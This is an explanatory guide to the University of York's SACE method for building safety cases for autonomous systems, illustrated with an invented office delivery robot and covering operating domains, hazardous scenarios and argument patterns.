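# SACE: Building a Safety Case for a Whole Autonomous System

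## What SACE is and what it asks a developer to show

SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, is free guidance from the University of York on how to show that an autonomous system is safe enough to put into use. SACE defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions free from direct human control. Driverless cars, delivery robots and insulin pumps that change a patient's dose without waiting for a nurse all fit this definition. SACE sets out 31 activities in eight stages. Their main product is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

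Safety cases are much older than autonomous systems. Engineers have long counted on the operator of a conventional machine, who can usually cope when something unexpected happens. An autonomous system has no operator, so its developers have to work out in advance what it may encounter and show that it will choose a safe course of action.

The example throughout is an invented robot that carries small packages along the corridors of an office building, among staff and visitors, and relies on people to load and unload it. All figures given for the robot are illustrative.

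### Authors, versions and readers

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is at version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026. The seven authors are Richard Hawkins, Rob Alexander, Matt Osborne, Mike Parsons, Mark Nicholson, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university funded the work. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), the same group without Alexander, published version 1 under the same title on 29 July 2022. Most of the 2026 changes concern verification. The top-level argument is the same in both versions, so a team that started from the 2022 text doesn't need to rebuild its safety case from the top.

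SACE is written for safety engineers, system engineers and developers, and the reviewers and assessors who judge the result. The word "shall" marks a required element, while passages labelled "note" or "example" only clarify. The document is described as guidance only, so its requirements bind only people who choose to follow it. A developer who does "shall" validate the description of the operating conditions and document the results, but Hawkins and colleagues offer their top-level argument as a general form and don't mandate its exact structure. An assessor could therefore fault a missing validation report, but not a diagram that differs from theirs but keeps the same characteristics.

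The University of York, which published SACE, called it the first methodology to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems in *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022). Related guidance already existed, and the SACE guidance recommends that readers also know UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products (misprinted in the text as "UL4000"), and a set of safety objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body.

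### How to read a safety argument

A folder of test reports isn't a safety case, because nobody has yet said which claim each report supports or why those claims add up to safety. The argument supplies that reasoning. SACE draws its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that began at York in the early 1990s and that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines. A very small argument for the office robot might contain these elements:

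| Element | Shape | In the robot's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The robot is acceptably safe to operate in the office |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The list of the robot's hazards |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard on the list |
| Supporting goal | Rectangle | The risk of the robot hitting a person is acceptably low |
| Supporting goal | Rectangle | The risk of the robot blocking an escape route is acceptably low |
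| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Braking test results |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Corridor lighting stays on during working hours |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why an argument over hazards suits this robot |

The reader starts at the top with the overall claim. Below it is the strategy, and below that are the two claims about particular hazards. The braking results sit under the claim about hitting people. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and hollow-headed arrows mean "in the context of". A hollow diamond under the claim about the escape route marks it as undeveloped if nobody has worked on it yet. Loops are not allowed, because a claim whose arrows led back to it would be supporting itself.

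An argument pattern is the same kind of diagram with the specific details left out. Placeholders appear in curly brackets, such as {AS} for the name of the autonomous system. A solid ball on an arrow means that the developer repeats the branch as many times as necessary, for example once per requirement, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches. The developer fills in the placeholders and makes the choices, which SACE calls instantiating the pattern. Under the GSN standard, a finished argument should normally contain no placeholders, so any left in a submitted safety case are worth asking about.

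Presenting an argument in GSN does not make it true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that the notation only documents what an author asserts. In his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave warned that starting a diagram with the claim that the aircraft is safe can lead people to confirm what they had assumed. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance done after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. He expects more from a better process than from new notations or tools. SACE also emphasizes process, pairing each argument pattern with the development activities meant to produce the evidence.

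### The top-level argument

The top claim of a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Each project has to define "sufficiently safe" for itself.

The developer then splits this claim in two at the boundary of the operating context. This context consists of the conditions within which the developer claims autonomous operation is safe (the operational domain model, or ODM), the tasks the system can do on its own (its autonomous capabilities), and the sequences of actions and events the system may go through (its operating scenarios). One branch of the argument claims that the system is sufficiently safe inside this context, and the other claims that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The second branch covers both planned departures, as when a technician takes manual control of the office robot and drives it to a workshop, and unplanned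 ones, as when somebody props open a fire door and the robot rolls out onto a loading ramp.

Just forbidding the robot from leaving its context would be simpler but insufficient, because the robot could still leave. A top claim about the system's whole operational life would be false if the robot were dangerous during the few minutes it spent on the ramp.

In the next step of the inside branch, the developer claims that all the hazardous scenarios are sufficiently mitigated. A hazardous scenario combines an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system that together could lead to harm. For example, a robot is following its planned path, a person is standing in that path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The developer supports the claim with a safe operating concept (SOC), which specifies how the whole system must behave so that these scenarios don't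 end in harm. The developer must then show that the team designed and developed the system to satisfy the SOC.

This reasoning holds only if three things are true at once:

- The list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.
- The SOC, if the system obeys it, deals with everything on the list.
- The system does obey the SOC.

Only the last of these is about how well the engineers built the robot. If the team never considered that children visit the office on family days, the robot could meet every requirement in its SOC and still hurt a child. Even extensive testing against those requirements might not reveal the gap.

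### The pattern that repeats at each tier

To support the claim that the system satisfies its SOC, SACE applies a second pattern once for each tier. A tier is one level of design breakdown, from the whole system down towards its components. Hawkins and colleagues don't fix the number of tiers, but they require a safety argument at each one.

They adapted the pattern from software. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly started from the observation that development processes differ a great deal but all pass through successive levels of design. At each level, engineers can fail to carry a safety requirement down properly from the level above. They can also choose a design that introduces a new way for the system to fail.

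SACE's version has a claim for each of these problems. At a given tier, the developer first lists the safety requirements that apply there. For every requirement on the list, a separate claim states that the design at this tier addresses it. The developer can support that claim with evidence gathered at this tier, or by showing that the design one tier down addresses the requirement, or both; the diagram labels the choice "at least 1 of 2". Taking the route down a tier starts the whole pattern again with that tier's requirements and design. (The written explanation sends the reader back to a strategy numbered S2 at this point. In the diagram the repeated part begins at S3, and S2 belongs to the top-level argument.)

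Besides the claims about requirements, each tier has one claim that the developer has acceptably managed the potential hazardous failures at that tier. Hazardous failures are deviations from intended behaviour that the chosen design makes possible and that could cause harm. For example, if the office robot must give way to people, the next tier down might call for a camera that detects them, but a smeared lens could then hide a person from the robot. In the software catalogue, Hawkins and Kelly let developers omit this claim at some tiers if they could justify doing so. The SACE text describes no such exception.

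### Why so many of the arguments are about confidence

Several boxes in these diagrams refer to documents: the operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios, the SOC, and the requirements and design at each tier. The main argument assumes each document is sound. Where the reader needs a reason to believe that, SACE adds an assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square, to show that a separate argument must justify confidence in that element.

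The device comes from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They objected that safety cases mixed explanations of how the design reduces a risk with reasons to trust the analysis, all in one diagram. The diagrams grew large and rambling, writers added items "just in case", and weak spots became hard to see. Hawkins and colleagues proposed keeping only what bears directly on hazards in the safety argument, and moving the reasons for trust into confidence arguments linked to it at marked points.

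The small robot argument above has three places where such a point could go:

- On the link from the top claim to its strategy, it would ask for reasons to think that dealing with the listed hazards is enough to make the robot safe.
- On the link to the hazard list, it would ask whether this list is right for this building and whether competent people produced it carefully.
- On the link to the braking results, it would ask whether the tests suit the claim and whether the testers ran them properly, on the correct version of the robot.

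According to Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, a confidence argument at any of these points should give a sceptical reader positive grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why those gaps are too small to cause concern. They call such a gap an assurance deficit. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on its design documents. One deficit is that an engineer might have used the wrong version of a document. Another is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that even an accurate document would not describe the device in use. The suggested reply to the second is that there are no reports of patients doing this, and that checks inside the pump would very probably reveal it.

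Five of SACE's eight argument patterns are confidence arguments of this kind. They back the five documents listed earlier, while the other three patterns develop claims in the main argument. Hawkins and colleagues explain this balance by the importance of managing uncertainty in autonomous systems, and the family-day example shows why that is reasonable. An attentive operator may make up for gaps in a machine's hazard list on the day, but the office robot's list has to be adequate more or less without that help.

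Still, a confidence argument is qualitative and doesn't measure confidence. The inventors of the approach left it to others to add numbers if they find them useful. Two competent assessors could read the same list of remaining gaps and disagree about whether those gaps are acceptable.

### The eight stages

Each stage produces the documents for one part of the argument and ends with the developer instantiating the matching pattern.

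| Stage | What the developer does | What the stage's argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context assurance | Define and validate what the system does on its own, where, and in which scenarios | Confidence in the operating context |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios identification | Analyse interactions and decisions to find those that could lead to harm | Confidence in the list of hazardous scenarios |
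| 3. Safe operating concept assurance | Specify safe behaviour for the whole system and validate it | Confidence in the SOC |
| 4. Safety requirements assurance | Turn the SOC into safety requirements for each tier | Confidence in the requirements |
| 5. Design assurance | Create, review and justify the design at each tier | Confidence in the design |
| 6. Hazardous failures management | Find failures the design makes possible and define mitigations | The claim that those failures are acceptably managed |
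| 7. Out of context operation assurance | Assure recognition of the ODM boundary, transitions across it and behaviour beyond it | The claim of safety outside the operating context |
| 8. Verification assurance | Choose, justify and carry out tests or formal verification | The claim that evidence shows each requirement is satisfied |

The SACE stages are numbered, but a project is expected to go through them several times. Every stage connects to a thread labelled "Feedback and Iterate", and what a team learns in one stage can force it to reopen any other. For example, a robot's designers might decide at stage 5 that it will call the lift over the building's wireless network. Somebody then points out that a dropped connection could leave the robot standing in the lift doorway. Nobody had thought of this hazardous scenario at stage 2, so the team goes back and adds it, checks whether the SOC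 covers it, and revises the safety requirements that follow. The team also has to revise the arguments for those stages. Otherwise the safety case will still include an argument that the original list of hazardous scenarios is complete, which the team knows is false.

### What SACE takes for granted and what it leaves out

SACE adds to an ordinary system safety process and doesn't replace one. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the developer already has such a process running alongside. They don't prescribe which, but it must have certain features:

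- Analysis of the system yields safety requirements at several levels of the design.
- Requirements at each level keep the intent of those above and trace back to them.
- Engineers allocate the requirements to the components that will implement them.
- Verification at each level of integration provides evidence that the system satisfies them.
- Analysts look throughout for common cause failures, where one event disables several parts at once, and the requirements reflect what they find.

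SACE acknowledges the influence of ARP 4754A, a recommended practice for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Aerospace companies already follow this kind of process. A robotics start-up may not, and would have to put the basic process in place before SACE could be of much use.

SACE covers only part of the safety work. It begins once there is a concept for the system, continues through setting requirements for sub-systems, and ends with verification of the sub-systems and the whole system. Individual components need other guidance, which for machine learning components is York's companion document, AMLAS. SACE also concentrates on hazards that come from autonomy. The conventional safety process would deal with a battery fire in the office robot, and the full safety case has to include both kinds of hazard.

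SACE also excludes groups of systems working together. It covers one system and its encounters with others, so it applies to two robots meeting in a corridor, but not to the extra risks that arise when ten robots share out a building's deliveries. Legal and ethical judgements are also out of scope. Somebody else decides how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and the developer uses that decision as the acceptance criteria.

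Of SACE's exclusions, safety management in operation is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the method. All of SACE's activities take place before deployment. They may consider later maintenance and use, but they don't include monitoring the robot in service, investigating its near misses or reassessing it after a software update. Yet the claim at the top of the argument covers the system's entire operational life. A developer who completes all eight stages has therefore supported that claim as of the day of deployment, but must do more to keep supporting it once the building, the staff or the robot changes. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose one way to do this. They would mark "operational claim points" in the design-time argument, much as assurance claim points mark the need for confidence, and attach a separate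 argument about safety in operation to each one.

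## Defining where, when and how the system may operate

In Stage 1, the developer sets the limits of the operating context by defining the system's autonomous capabilities, its operational domain model (ODM) and its operating scenarios. The developer validates the ODM and the scenarios before filling in the stage's argument pattern.

### What the system does on its own

The developer begins with a written concept for the system agreed with the stakeholders, such as a set of use cases, and uses it to identify which tasks the system will perform without a person. These are usually only some of the tasks the system can perform. For example, a car with a traffic-jam pilot drives itself in slow queues, and the driver handles the rest of the journey.

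Where a person and the system share a task, Hawkins and colleagues ask for a clear statement of the limits and of who is responsible for what. People load the office robot, so its capability definition should also state who checks that a package is secure before the robot sets off. Otherwise the staff may assume that the robot weighs and balances its load, while the engineers assume that the staff have checked it.

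Capabilities and ODM depend on each other, so the developer usually has to go back and forth between them. If the building has heavy fire doors that the robot can't open, either the engineers give it a way to open them or the ODM excludes the routes behind them. SACE doesn't require a validation report on the capabilities, so an assessor who doubts the list of capabilities has to compare it with the agreed concept.

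### The ODM and its counterpart for road vehicles

Engineers always make assumptions about where and when people will use a product, and the ODM records those assumptions. If engineers don't write an assumption down, the robot may encounter conditions that nobody designed it for.

Car developers use the term operational design domain (ODD). FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines it as the conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The definition comes from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO has marked for revision. SACE treats the ODD as the automotive name for the ODM, but the ODM covers only conditions in which the developer can demonstrate acceptable safety. If engineers designed the office robot to work in dim corridors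 but had no evidence yet that it was safe there, those corridors would fall within its ODD as the glossary defines it, but not its ODM.

For road vehicles, the standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. It also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the real-world conditions where people will deploy the vehicle) and the current operational domain (the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment). For the office robot, the target domain is the building. By comparing the building with the ODM, a team can discover that the ODM covers only level floors but the building has a ramp.

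The terms aren't settled. FAME lists the target and current domains as synonyms of the ODD, but ISO defines each separately. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Andreas Richter of Volkswagen said the industry isn't always clear about the vocabulary. He was speaking at a 2026 seminar held by ASAM, an association that publishes standards for automotive simulation and testing.

Three other documents complement or parallel the ISO standard:

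- BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025) is a free guide to applying ISO 34503 from the British standards body. Its 2020 edition was a taxonomy in its own right, which informed the ISO standard.
- ASAM (2025) published OpenODD 1.0.0, a free format for writing ODDs that software can read, with rules for including or excluding particular conditions.
- China has a national standard, GB/T 45312—2025, on "operational design conditions", to which OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions* aligns its registry.

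Version 1.1 of SACE cites none of these. It refers car developers to a 2018 report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The report's taxonomy draws on more than 50 sources. A developer of a driverless shuttle should therefore follow SACE for the argument but use the newer standards for the description. The office robot's developers can still use the three headings, even though the standards concern road vehicles.

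### Looking beyond the robot's job

A team that lists only what the robot needs for its deliveries will produce a short ODM covering corridors, doors, desks and recipients. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) distinguishes these mission interactions from non-mission interactions, which are unrelated to the task but happen anyway. For example, a robot waiter's mission involves customers, drinks and tables, but the robot may also encounter a hole in the floor, a child who isn't ordering anything, or a guide dog. Design engineers often overlook these encounters. With conventional machines, an operator deals with them or the owner restricts the environment so that few occur.

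SACE requires developers to consider non-mission interactions when they choose the elements of the ODM. Environmental survey hazard analysis is one way to search for these interactions. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reports several small trials of the method at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. The analyst goes through a set of guide-words that classify features of the environment, partly by the shape they would present to the robot's sensors, and asks what could go wrong with each. For example, "line-like" might make the analyst think of a cable trailing across the corridor, and "point-like" of a dropped doorstop.

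The safety engineers who would need the method most have done little testing of it. Harper and Caleb-Solly report generally positive reactions at workshops, but most participants were robotics researchers and students, and few were practising safety engineers.

Existing lists also help. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists many things that a developer of road vehicles could easily forget, including funeral processions, draft animals, spilled cargo, and people who can't or needn't follow the usual rules, such as children and people under the influence. In an office, the equivalents include a fire drill that fills the corridor, a removal crew carrying a desk on its side, and a person who has fainted.

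### How much detail to include

The hardest choice in writing an ODM is how much detail to give about each element. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of too little detail. An ODM for an office robot might list "walls" and "doors", but some sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can't detect translucent ones, so the ODM should specify the material. An ODM for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area might list "people", but children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so they should be separate elements.

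Extra detail multiplies the number of combinations of operating conditions. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of three types of road and two times of day, which make 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. If the office robot's ODM had eight elements with four levels each, there would be 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Simulating each one for a minute on a single computer would take about 45 days without a break. Adding a fifth level to one element would raise the number of combinations to 81,920.

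A team can cut this down by asking which elements affect each other. Floor condition and load weight both affect braking, while wall material and light level both affect detection. If the eight elements fell into two independent groups of four, the team could analyse each group separately, with 2 × 4⁴ = 512 combinations in total. But the team would need to justify treating the groups as independent. Water on the floor, for example, belongs in both groups because it changes braking and also reflects the ceiling lights into a camera.

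A reasonable rule is to split an element when the difference could change what the system detects, how it should behave or how badly somebody could be hurt. Under this rule, glass and plaster walls would be separate elements, but blue and green carpet of the same pile probably wouldn't. The developer can revisit the choice later, which is an expected part of SACE because work on the operating scenarios often reveals that an element is too coarse.

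### The office robot's ODM

With ISO's three headings, the core of the robot's ODM looks like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Heading | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Walls may be opaque or glass | Some sensors can't detect glass |
| Scenery | Dry floors, with guaranteed braking of 1.0 m/s² | Braking determines stopping distance |
| Scenery | Wet floors, with guaranteed braking of 0.6 m/s² | The robot needs more room to stop |
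| Environmental conditions | Light of at least 100 lux | Cameras need enough light to detect people |
| Dynamic elements | People walking at up to 1.5 m/s | An approaching person closes the gap while the robot brakes |
| Dynamic elements | The robot itself, at up to 1.5 m/s | Stopping distance rises with the square of speed |

The separate entries for dry and wet floors show why granularity matters. A robot travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* covers *v*²/2*a* before it stops. At top speed this is 1.125 m on a dry floor and 1.875 m on a wet one, excluding reaction time. A single entry for "hard floors" would hide the fact that the wet-floor distance is two thirds longer. The braking rates depend on the robot's tyres and load as well as the floor, so somebody will have to test them.

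If the ODM includes glass walls, the developer is claiming in the safety case that the robot is safe around them, so the robot needs a suitable sensor or a reliable map of where the glass is. The developer could exclude glass from the ODM instead, but would then have to keep the robot away from every glass wall in the building.

The limit on people's speed is the weakest entry. Somebody running for a lift easily exceeds 1.5 m/s, which puts the robot outside its ODM even if it has kept to its route. Stage 7 covers recognising and responding to such moments. But people in an ordinary office will exceed the limit several times a day, so it is probably too low, and the team would do better to raise it and design for the higher speed. The lighting figure needs similar scrutiny if the corridor lights switch off when no one is around, because a robot on its own might not trigger them.

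"People" is also too broad a category here, for the same reason as in the shuttle bus example. Children visit this building on family days, so the team should list them separately, along with wheelchair users and guide dogs.

### Scenes and scenarios

The ODM describes conditions but not what happens in them. The developer describes that in operating scenarios, each covering the system, its activities or goals, and the static and dynamic environment.

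A scene is a snapshot of the environment and everyone in it at one moment. A scenario begins with a scene and follows the actions and events that lead to later ones. SACE gives the example of a robot and a person approaching a right-angled bend in a corridor from opposite directions. If, for illustration, each is 6 m from the corner and moving at 1.5 m/s, and solid walls hide them from each other, the opening scene looks harmless, with about 8.5 m between them in a straight line. Four seconds later, both reach the corner. The risk of collision is clear only from the sequence, so a list of scenes, however thorough, can't replace the scenarios.

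ISO 34503 makes a similar distinction for cars, in which a scenario adds behaviour, events and triggers to part of the ODD or to conditions outside it. A developer should therefore be able to trace each of the robot's scenarios back to elements of the ODM. If a scenario involves something missing from the ODM, such as a trolley being pushed along the corridor, the developer has found either a gap in the ODM or a scenario that belongs outside it.

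### The scenarios nobody identified

SACE illustrates the limits of this work with a diagram. The largest area represents all the scenarios that could happen in the real world, and a smaller area within it represents the known ones. The ODM's boundary encloses some known scenarios and some unknown ones.

The known scenarios inside the ODM go forward to hazard analysis. The other branch of the safety case deals with scenarios outside the ODM. The greatest danger comes from scenarios inside the ODM that nobody has identified.

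Two people might carry a large mirror along the corridor towards the office robot, which may see only a reflection of empty corridor. The floor is dry, the lights are on and the people are walking slowly, so everything in the ODM is within its limits and the robot has no reason to treat the situation as out of bounds. If the team never thought of mirrors, no one assessed this scenario or designed a mitigation for it, but the safety case still claims that the robot is safe in these conditions.

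Narrowing the ODM can reduce this danger, but doesn't always. A robot restricted to night-time deliveries will meet fewer people and probably fewer mirrors, but more cleaning machines and wet floors, which a team that studied the building by day may know less about. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that resilience, the ability to adapt safely to unplanned events, is an important requirement for autonomous systems, partly because some in-scope scenarios will always be missing from the list.

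### Filling in the argument

The Stage 1 argument pattern has five claims.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | The operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation | G1.2 and G1.4 |
| G1.2 | The ODM correctly defines the scope within which the system can safely carry out its autonomous capabilities | G1.3 and G1.5 |
| G1.3 | The ODM specifies a given element to an appropriate level of detail (repeated for each element) | The ODM itself |
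| G1.4 | The team has completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios | Scenario validation report |
| G1.5 | The ODM includes information on every element that may affect safe performance of the capabilities | ODM validation report |

For the robot, one instance of G1.3 would state that the ODM specifies corridor walls to an appropriate level of detail. The pattern's evidence for this is weak, because an assessor can see from the ODM that it distinguishes glass from plaster, but not why it doesn't also need to distinguish clear glass from frosted. SACE requires the validation of the ODM to check its level of detail, so the validation report ought to contain reasons that the developer can cite here.

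G1.2 is also a stronger claim than its support justifies. Hawkins and colleagues take it to mean that the system can safely carry out its capabilities throughout the ODM. That includes the worst combination of conditions, in which a fully loaded robot is moving at top speed on a wet floor in 100 lux, beside a glass wall, with somebody walking towards it. But G1.3 and G1.5 concern only how well the ODM describes the environment. Nobody can know at Stage 1 whether the finished robot will be safe in those conditions, so G1.2 depends on the requirements, design and verification that come later.

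### Can an ODM be complete?

Taken literally, G1.1 and G1.4 are claims of completeness. But Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that developers can't list every operating scenario in detail for a complex, open environment such as a city street, because there are too many. Their instruction for validation asks only for evidence that the scenarios are "sufficiently complete and correct". ISO likewise states that no practical ODD will be exhaustive enough to cover everything in the target domain, and Koopman and Fratrik describe any list like theirs as unlikely to be complete.

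An office is a less open environment than a street because its owner controls the doors and the lighting, but its occupants still bring in mirrors, dogs and birthday balloons. The realistic question is how much each kind of validation can contribute.

Reviewers are good at finding omissions that one of them knows about, but they can't find something none of them has ever thought of. SACE therefore calls for a range of experienced stakeholders. For the robot, a cleaner who knows which corridors stay wet until nine may be more useful than another robotics engineer. A consistent format for the scenarios also makes it easier for reviewers to see what is missing.

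SACE gives simulation the modest role here of making sure reviewers understand the scenarios correctly. A reviewer who watches the robot and a person arrive at the corner together may ask what happens if the person is pushing a trolley. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. Harper and Caleb-Solly add that when an event doesn't occur in simulation, the analyst can't tell whether it really is rare or errors in the simulator have hidden it.

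The strongest check is to compare the list with field data, because those scenarios arose in operation and weren't chosen by the developer. A single unlisted scenario proves that the list is incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove that it is complete. If a robot runs for 600 hours in a supervised trial without meeting an unlisted scenario, and such scenarios occur at random and at a steady rate, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 200 hours. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year could still meet an average of ten a year. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use, which would be false if, for example, the trial ended before the office party season. The first robot of its kind has no earlier fleet to provide field data, so its developers have to arrange a trial or use data from a similar system.

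Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest a more attainable aim: analysts should be able to show that they considered every category of environmental feature, even if they can't show that they identified every instance. For the robot, the team might show that it considered reflective objects as a category and tested several, without claiming to have identified them all. Even this wouldn't prove completeness. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that their original guide-words were not formally derived, so the categories themselves may have gaps. A developer who follows SACE should therefore word completeness claims carefully and record the remaining gaps as assurance deficits.

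### How an assessor can spot a weak ODM

Many weaknesses are visible in single entries. ISO asks for an ODD definition that is testable and has an objective boundary, and an assessor can apply the same standard to any ODM. Imagine that the robot's developers had submitted these entries:

| Entry | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|
| "Adequate lighting" | How many lux, and measured where in the corridor? |
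| "Walls and doors" | What are they made of, and can the sensors detect each material? |
| "Wet floors" | Wet with what, and does the robot still brake at 0.6 m/s² on soapy water? |
| "People walking at up to 1.5 m/s" | Did anyone time people in this building? |
| "No children" | Who keeps them away from the robot on family days? |

The last entry has the most serious fault, because an exclusion protects people only if someone or something enforces it. The speed entry gives a specific number, but it equals the robot's own top speed, which suggests that the developers described the environment their robot can handle without checking whether the building matches it.

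Other weaknesses appear only when the assessor reads the document as a whole. Every element may relate to deliveries, with no sign that the team looked for non-mission interactions. The team may also have set a limit for each condition without considering combinations, such as a wet floor in poor light. The assessor can also check the revision history, since SACE expects the ODM to grow or shrink as later work reveals more about the system. If the team can't name an element that it added or split as a result of validation, the validation may have been little more than a sign-off.

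## Finding hazardous scenarios by analysing the system's decisions

In Stage 2, the developer uses the ODM and operating scenarios from Stage 1 to work out which scenarios could end in harm. The developer concentrates on the points where the system makes a decision. For each one, they list the options, consider what would happen under each, and keep the combinations of situation and option that could hurt somebody. The rest of the safety case has to deal with the resulting list of hazardous scenarios.

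### Why SACE looks at decisions

SACE models an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a barometer that senses air pressure, from which the system derives its altitude. Sensed and derived properties make up the system's world model. The system uses this model to choose a course of action and then carries it out, which may change the environment it senses next.

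In the office robot, a lidar measures distances, and software uses them to detect a box 3 m ahead. The robot then chooses to steer round the box, and its motors turn the wheels. Only the choice to steer is a decision in SACE's sense, because Hawkins and colleagues count detecting an object as understanding. Likewise, a medical device that classifies a patient's vital signs is still at the understanding step. Its decision is whether to change the medication.

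A mistake in understanding doesn't always lead to harm. If the robot misses the box but turns into an office before reaching it, no harm results. The robot may also hurt somebody after detecting the box correctly, if it drives on anyway. SACE therefore treats faulty understanding as a possible cause of harm, and the decision as what finally determines whether the outcome is safe.

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) describe almost the same method that SACE uses here in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. They point out that in a conventional system either a person makes the decisions or programmers have fixed the rules in advance. Engineers could therefore treat safe decision-making mainly as a matter of training, procedures and supervision, but these measures don't help when a machine makes the decisions.

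The line between understanding and deciding isn't always clear. Suppose the robot's detector reports an object only when its confidence is above 60%. Raising this threshold would produce fewer false detections but more missed objects. The threshold is part of understanding, but whoever sets it is judging which mistake does more harm. Some learned systems convert camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate decision step to analyse.

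### Breaking a scenario into steps

The analyst begins by fixing where an operating scenario starts and ends. The start is often the event that triggers it, and the end is the point at which the system has completed it successfully. The analyst then lists the steps in between and marks two types:

- At an understanding point, the system needs information about the environment. The analyst writes this as a yes/no question.
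- At a decision point, the system has to choose between courses of action.

Finally, the analyst identifies which steps involve elements of the ODM. Part of a delivery by the office robot might look like this:

| Step | Type | ODM elements involved |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the post room with a package | Start | Post room door |
| Is there an object in the planned path? | Understanding point | People, bags, glass walls, lighting |
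| Keep going, slow down, change path or stop? | Decision point | People, objects, floor condition |
| Is the next corner blind? | Understanding point | Walls, doors, parked trolleys |
| Keep the same speed or slow down for the corner? | Decision point | People beyond the corner, floor condition |
| The robot reaches the recipient's desk | End | Recipient, desk |

SACE doesn't prescribe a notation for this analysis. Osborne and colleagues draw an activity diagram, a kind of flow chart, with diamonds for the understanding and decision points and circles for the options. They found that use cases and sequence diagrams, which an earlier method for robots uses, don't make the decisions explicit.

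They also record the assumptions and preconditions behind each diagram, such as the battery having enough charge for the task. An assessor should read these carefully because each one excludes situations from the analysis. If every diagram assumes a charged battery, nobody will examine what the robot decides when its battery runs low in a lift doorway.

A missing decision point does even more damage, since the analyst never lists its options at all. (The instructions for the next activity say that the decision points come from Activity 3. In fact, the analyst identifies them in Activity 5, the activity just described.)

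### Going through every option

At each decision point, the analyst combines the real state of the environment with the system's belief state, which is how the system's model represents the environment. The analyst then works out what would happen under each option.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that may have an object in its planned path. The object is there or it isn't, the robot believes it is there or doesn't, and the robot has four options, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. The guidance includes only nine of them, labelled as an extract. The table below lists all 16, with asterisks marking the seven missing from the guidance, which are filled in here for the office robot.

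| Object there? | Robot believes it is? | Continue at same speed | Continue more slowly | Change path | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | "Not possible" | Possible obstruction |
| No | Yes | Safe, but only by luck* | Safe but slow* | Possible collision with someone alongside* | Possible obstruction or collision from behind* |
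| No | No | Safe | Safe but slow* | Possible collision with someone alongside* | Possible obstruction or collision from behind* |

The guidance lists nothing for a phantom object, one the robot believes is there but isn't. "Safe, but only by luck" describes a robot that drives straight at such an object. No harm results, but the same rule would drive the robot into a real box, so a row with a harmless outcome exposes a fault in the decision logic.

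Osborne and colleagues do include the phantom in a similar table, for a robot approaching a blind corner. They judge that stopping for a phantom is potentially unsafe because the stop is sudden, and they derive a requirement that the robot must not falsely detect blind corners. (Their text calls these cases false negatives, but detecting something that isn't there is a false positive.)

The guidance marks a change of path as "not possible" when the robot is unaware of the object. It defines this option as changing path to keep a safe separation, and a robot can't deliberately avoid something it doesn't know about. But the robot could still change path for another reason, such as to take a shorter route. In the corresponding row, Osborne and colleagues call the outcome safe, though the robot's understanding is wrong. Analysts should describe options as movements, without their purpose, or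 they may rule out something the robot can do.

The outcome for changing path is "safe" only with respect to the object. The robot could steer round a box and into somebody who is overtaking it.

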